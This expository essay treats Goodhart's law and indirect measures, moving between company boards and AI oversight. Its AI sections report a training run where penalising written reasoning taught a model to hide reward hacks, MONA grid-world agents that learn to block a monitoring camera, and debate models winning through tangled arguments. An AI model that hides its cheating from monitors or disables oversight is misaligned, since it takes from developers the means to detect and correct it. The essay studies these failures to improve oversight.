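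An unannounced audit can stay informative even if it carries a penalty. Suppose an auditor checks 20 ambulance records drawn at random from 1,000. Staff don't know which 20 to tidy up beforehand, so they can be sure of passing only if none of the 1,000 is false. Advance warning removes this advantage, as when English hospitals brought in extra staff while the government was measuring emergency waits. Small audits also often miss rare cheating. If 5 percent of the records are false, 20 checks have a 64 percent chance of finding at least one, but if only 0.5 percent are false, the chance is about 10 percent.

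The reasoning that a model writes before it answers gives AI developers a useful held-out measure. A model that is about to cheat on a programming task often mentions the trick there, where a monitor can read it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally turned this measure into a target, because a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the written reasoning.

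Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. By the end, features of the solutions that suggest hacking had become 26 percent more common, while words related to hacking had become 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning. A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the features tracked the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

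In a comparable run where training no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. The penalty is therefore probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking in the other run, though two runs are not enough to tell how large the effect would be in a bigger model. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

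Leaving the reasoning alone does not make it fully reliable, since about one hack in nine went unmentioned in it from the beginning. Cheng also points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what it writes in its reasoning better than any other current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because no benchmark for it existed. A developer who relies on a held-out measure therefore needs to test whether the model can manipulate it.

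### Why old benchmarks kept working

AI researchers have long reused held-out tests. To make a benchmark, they split a collection of examples in two, train models on one part and rank them by their accuracy on the other. According to statistical theory, access to the test part should be restricted, but researchers put it online and competed on it for years.

In principle, reuse can ruin such a test. Suppose it has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a competitor submits 200 sets of random answers. About 100 of these will score above 50 percent. If the competitor keeps those and answers each question by majority vote among them, the combined answers will score about 60 percent on this test, because the competitor selected lucky guesses, but only about 50 percent on any new one.

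Actual competitors seem to have done little of this. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had competed on for almost a decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percent on the new CIFAR-10 test and by 11 to 14 percent on the new ImageNet test. But each gain on the old tests went with a larger gain on the new ones. If the leading models had merely exploited the old tests, their lead should have shrunk on the new ones. The researchers concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle, where a fresh test decided the final ranking, and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

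Moritz Hardt, one of the computer scientists who introduced strategic classification, has written a book on why this worked. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". His article *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* argues that when a benchmark is reused, the ranking of models remains reliable but their scores do not. Researchers built a data set called ImageNot, which resembled ImageNet only in size, and retrained the main models of the period on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. A developer could therefore trust an old benchmark to show which of two models was better, but not how often either would be right on other data.

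ImageNet is an exception to the popular wording of Goodhart's law, because it was a target for most of a decade yet remained a good measure for choosing between models. One likely reason is that the test answers influenced the models only through researchers' decisions about which designs to keep. This left much less room to exploit the test than training on the answers would have.

Hardt thinks that language models have weakened this protection. They learn from huge collections of web pages, which may include the test questions or similar ones, so a worse model can score higher because it has seen more such material. He suggests training every model on the same practice questions just before the test.

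Developers also now combine many tests into one ranking, and the order of the leaders can depend on which other models are included. Suppose model A beats model B on three of five tests, B beats A on the other two, and each model gets a point for every rival it beats on a test. A leads by 3 points to 2. Adding a weak model C, which comes last on A's three tests but finishes between B and A on the other two, changes the scores to 6 for A, 7 for B and 2 for C. B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed.

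People can also no longer easily judge the best models. Other models can judge them, but they favour their own answers. Developers can correct for this with a small number of human judgements, but when the new model is at least as good as the judge, adding the judge's scores, even with the best correction, helps no more than doubling the number of human judgements would.

### Reading the metric as evidence about the goal

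A stated metric contains information about the goal even when maximising it would be a mistake. Its designer had certain cases in mind, and would probably have written a different metric if this one gave bad results in those cases. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues used this observation to develop a method for AI systems called inverse reward design. The system considers various goals the designer might have had, and estimates how likely a sensible designer with each goal would have been to write the given reward. In symbols, P(*G* | *M*) is proportional to P(*M* | *G*) × P(*G*), where *M* is the stated metric and *G* a possible goal. The system is cautious about actions that would be good under some of the likely goals but bad under others.

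A chief executive could reason in the same way about a bonus for earnings. Suppose she initially thinks it equally likely that the board does or does not care about research. The directors know that earlier executives cut research to raise earnings, so she judges that a board that cared about research would have had a 20 percent chance of choosing this bonus, and a board that did not care would have had an 80 percent chance. After seeing the bonus, she should be 80 percent sure that the board does not care about research.

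Suppose the firm gets its first chance to sell customers' personal data, for $5 million. The bonus is no evidence of whether the directors would approve, because none of them had thought of such a sale when the board wrote the scheme, and a board that hated the idea would have written the same one. If the executive sees a 20 percent chance that the directors would count the sale as costing the firm $50 million, its expected value is 5 − 0.2 × 50, a loss of $5 million. An executive who read the bonus as evidence of what the directors want would therefore refuse or ask the board, while one who simply maximised the bonus would sell the data.

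The calculation requires a list of possible goals and a probability for each. If whoever draws up the list never considers that customers' privacy might matter, the method won't reveal the omission. Neth raises a similar difficulty about having an AI system learn people's preferences, which he considers no easier than constructing a proxy. Too much caution is also a danger, because a system that treats every unfamiliar option as a possible disaster will never do anything new.

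Inverse reward design also helps only if the agent wants to serve the goal. The executive still receives the bonus if she sells the data, which may lead her to persuade herself that the board would not have minded. AI developers are in a better position because they can try to build the method into the system.

### Approving the plan instead of the result

A board could pay executives for good decisions instead of good results. It would judge each decision when it was made and never revise that judgement when the results came in. An executive would then gain nothing from secretly preparing a trick to inflate profits three years later.

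Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) trains AI systems on this principle. The system learns to maximise approval over only the next step or few steps, while an overseer who thinks further ahead decides what to approve. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) studies this method in a simulated four-by-four grid, where an agent should make a single delivery while monitored by a camera. The agent can score twice if it first moves a box in front of the camera.

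Suppose each delivery earns one point. Ordinary training credits an action with all the points that follow it, so blocking the camera earns two points and the agent learns to do it. Under MONA with a horizon of one step, the agent learns only from the overseer's opinion of that step. An overseer who sees no good reason to block the camera gives that action a low mark, and the later points don't count in its favour.

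| Training method | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | None observed | 11.9% |

The figures for ordinary training and the perfect overseer come from data that the original MONA researchers released, not from a new run. Heath's own experiments replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. It consisted of two models, one predicting the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other predicting the chance that it would lead to hacking. The overseer's approval was the difference between these two chances.

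The absence of hacking under the learned overseer is weak evidence that the method is safe. The agent in the best run trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. It usually failed at the delivery task, so it had probably not learned to block the camera either. Heath accepts that too little training is the likely explanation and presents the results as a pilot.

A larger problem is deciding what the overseer's approval should depend on. If it depends only on the overseer's own forecast, the agent will never learn a good plan that the overseer cannot recognise as good. The more it depends on what actually happened, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training, which the original researchers expected to make it less safe. MONA targets schemes that take several steps, so it does not stop an agent from flattering the overseer, which can earn approval at once.

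Debate between AI models could help an overseer who cannot judge a plan alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. Suppose one model argues that a company's 10,000 accounting entries are sound, and the other replies that entry 4,127 records a sale to a customer who does not exist. The judge then has to check only that entry.

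The method works if a lie is harder to defend than to expose. But training optimises for the judge's verdict, so it also rewards a model for sounding convincing. A dishonest model might win with an argument so long and tangled that neither its opponent nor the judge can find the mistake. In the accounting case, the judge can reduce this risk by giving credit only for claims that someone can check.

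### Asking people to explain their work

Theoretical computer scientists are trying to judge whether people understand the papers they submit. AI has made it much easier to prove theorems and write them up, so a long list of papers is weaker evidence of ability than it used to be. The Fields medallists who objected to the race to solve problems shared this concern about understanding.

The Symposium on the Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in the field, adopted experimental rules for 2027 (Computational Complexity, *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era*, 2026). Each author may appear on at most five submissions, and reviewers see the authors' names. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantial use. They must also send a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work and what is new about it.

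The video makes it harder to submit a paper that an author produced with a few prompts and never understood. AI could generate the video too, but according to the blog this is too expensive for now. Another concern in the blog is that reviewers may mark down non-native English speakers, although they still judge mainly the written paper. The limit of five papers may hurt students whose supervisor has many projects.

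A group of theory faculty has proposed something similar for hiring. Their statement, quoted in *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026), asks departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate, in addition to any earlier works. The department would then test how thoroughly the candidate understands those three, for instance in a blackboard talk.

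Under this rule a fourth recent paper adds nothing to an application, so candidates have less reason to split their work into many small papers. Live questions are also harder to prepare for than a video, because candidates can't script answers to questions they don't know in advance. A candidate who practised with an AI tutor until no question about the paper was a surprise would understand the paper by then, so preparing for this kind of test is mostly improvement rather than gaming.

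But this takes a lot of work from the people asking the questions. Fortnow once asked faculty candidates to upload a single paper, and he is not sure that his colleagues always read it. He also quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count." A department that lacks the time or expertise to ask serious questions may reward fluent speakers, as a company board can mistake a confident manner for ability. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could check how well candidates understand their work, though he expects departments to feel uneasy about it.

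### Aiming at something else

The economist John Kay argues in his 2010 book *Obliquity* that people often achieve complicated goals best by pursuing something else. In his view, profit follows when enthusiasts run a firm and try to excel at what it makes. The pharmaceutical researcher James Black, who inspired the book, used to tell colleagues there were easier ways to make money than drug research, but later decided he had been quite wrong. Kay contrasts this attitude with that of Imperial Chemical Industries, where Black once worked, which rewrote its mission statement in 1994 to emphasise shareholder value instead of industrial excellence.

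Models of omitted dimensions give one reason this might work. An executive who cares only about the bonus will neglect whatever it leaves out, but one who cares about the firm's products will look after their quality even without a metric for it. If a board can find such an executive, a flat salary or a weak bonus may be enough.

The evidence is much less convincing, because Kay's examples are firms and people whose success or failure was already known. Suppose 500 firms pursue excellence, of which 25 succeed spectacularly and 200 fail, and another 500 pursue profit, of which 10 succeed spectacularly and 50 fail. An author who studied only the spectacular successes would recommend pursuing excellence, without seeing that four times as many firms failed that way.

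A firm's success may also shape its stated aims, rather than the reverse. A successful firm is freer to talk about excellence, and a firm in trouble may rewrite its mission to reassure shareholders. A fairer test would be to sort firms by the aims they stated in some early year and then follow all of them, including those that closed. Even this test would rely on what firms said, and a firm that wanted only money could still publish a mission statement about excellence.

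### When the indirect test becomes a target

People chosen by an indirect test have a reason to prepare for it. Fortnow expects this to happen with statements about the use of AI in papers. The statements are informative while nobody's career depends on them, but once hiring committees use them to judge researchers, authors will write them carefully and perhaps misleadingly.

In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco argue that AI makes the problem worse. A school has to study a new exam and then change its teaching, and teachers often ignore even obvious ways to raise scores. When developers use a benchmark in a model's reward, training adapts the model to it directly, without relying on people who might object or forget. This is a strong argument against training on the tests used for oversight. It applies less to tests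 that developers keep out of training, as the long life of ImageNet suggests.

Even a secret test loses value when people use it for selection. Suppose a developer has 100 versions of a model. Sixty do not cheat, 30 cheat and mention it in their reasoning, and 10 cheat silently. If the developer discards every version that mentions cheating, 70 remain, and the proportion that cheat falls from 40 percent to about 14 percent. The selection was well worth making, but the reasoning of the remaining versions contains no sign of cheating, so the developer needs a different test to find the 10 that still cheat.

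A test stops being reliable sooner when people can learn more about it and when it is easier to fake. A competitor who sees the score after every attempt can exploit a test much faster than one who sees it once a year. An author can reword a disclosure in a minute, but would find it harder to fake an hour of detailed answers about a proof. The objection is therefore a reason to use indirect tests sparingly and to prefer those that are hard to fake, but not to give them up.

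### Replacing the proxy over time

If every proxy eventually stops serving the goal, an organisation could keep replacing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a precise method for this. For each dimension of the goal, they calculate how much the goal would gain from one more unit of resources. The proxy then covers only the dimensions with the largest and smallest gains, while the others stay fixed. Once the system has improved this proxy, they recalculate the gains and choose a new proxy.

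The table applies the method to the earlier example of a firm that divides limited resources between profit, staff trust and products in development. The goal is again the sum of the three.

| Proxy the board uses | Profit *x* | Trust *y* | Products *z* | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Profit and trust | 3.32 | 3.32 | 2 | 8.64 |
| Profit and products | 2.81 | 3.32 | 2.81 | 8.94 |
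| Profit and trust | 3.09 | 3.09 | 2.81 | 8.98 |

After the board changes the proxy three times, the firm's total is almost 9, the highest possible, even though the board never rewards all three dimensions at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process reaches the best state if their compactness condition holds.

Neth objects that the method requires knowledge the board lacks, which is why it needed a proxy in the first place. Any dimension may have to enter the proxy at some point, so the board must be able to measure them all. To know which dimension would gain most from extra resources, it must also measure how the goal responds to each. And it must hold the remaining dimensions fixed, which is hard if it cannot measure them. He adds that the proof depends on the compactness condition, which he considers too strict.

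He prefers a less demanding version, in which people need to know only whether the goal is rising or falling. They improve a proxy until things seem to get worse, then stop and look for a better one. This may not reach the best state, or even improve on the starting point, since the goal may fall from the first step. Harm can also appear late, as when an executive cuts research. Even a visible decline may have another cause. If a firm's position worsens in a recession, its bonus scheme might be adding to the decline or might be the only thing preventing a steeper one. For AI, the approach also assumes that people can switch the system off.

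Neth's version needs information about the direction of the goal, which a held-out measure can supply. His argument can also be used to defend people whom critics accuse of moving the goalposts when they dismiss a benchmark that AI systems have passed. If the benchmark was only ever a proxy for intelligence, it is reasonable to replace it once its faults become clear.

### How a board could use these methods

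For a board choosing a chief executive, the best of these methods is probably to question each candidate closely about a few past decisions. The candidate could pick one decision and the directors another, so that the candidate can't show only successes. The directors would ask what the candidate expected at the time, what the alternatives were and what would have changed the decision. A candidate whose record rests on one lucky product may have little to say about why it sold. But the directors need to know the industry well enough to recognise a poor answer, and they may underrate a good manager who decides by instinct.

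A board can learn things from a candidate's former subordinates that an interview does not reveal, as long as the board chooses whom to call. Suppose half the candidates are able, and each former subordinate judges a manager correctly 70 percent of the time, independently of the others. If the board calls three for each candidate and follows the majority, 78 percent of the candidates it approves will be able. If the candidates choose the referees, nearly all of them will get three warm recommendations, and the board will learn almost nothing.

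To judge plans instead of results, the directors could give each finalist the same file on a real problem at the firm and ask for a written proposal. One director would then argue against the favourite's proposal, using facts the others can check. This removes the luck that affects a company's past profits, but it favours people who write persuasively. A consultant may also have written the plan, which questions about the proposal would help to reveal.

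A candidate can easily claim enthusiasm for the firm's products in an interview. The board can give the claim more weight if the candidate has made a sacrifice for the products, such as turning down a better-paid job to finish developing one. When the directors write the new executive's contract, they can also explain which situations they had in mind when choosing the bonus, and ask the executive to consult them about profitable opportunities outside those situations.

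Held-out measures are most useful after a chief executive has been appointed, because a board that hires one every few years has too few cases to test its selection methods. An outside firm could survey the staff each year and report only to the directors. If the directors dismissed the executive over a bad result, later executives would learn to manage the survey results. After a bad result, the directors could instead visit a few branches of their own choosing, without notice, and ask people there what had changed.
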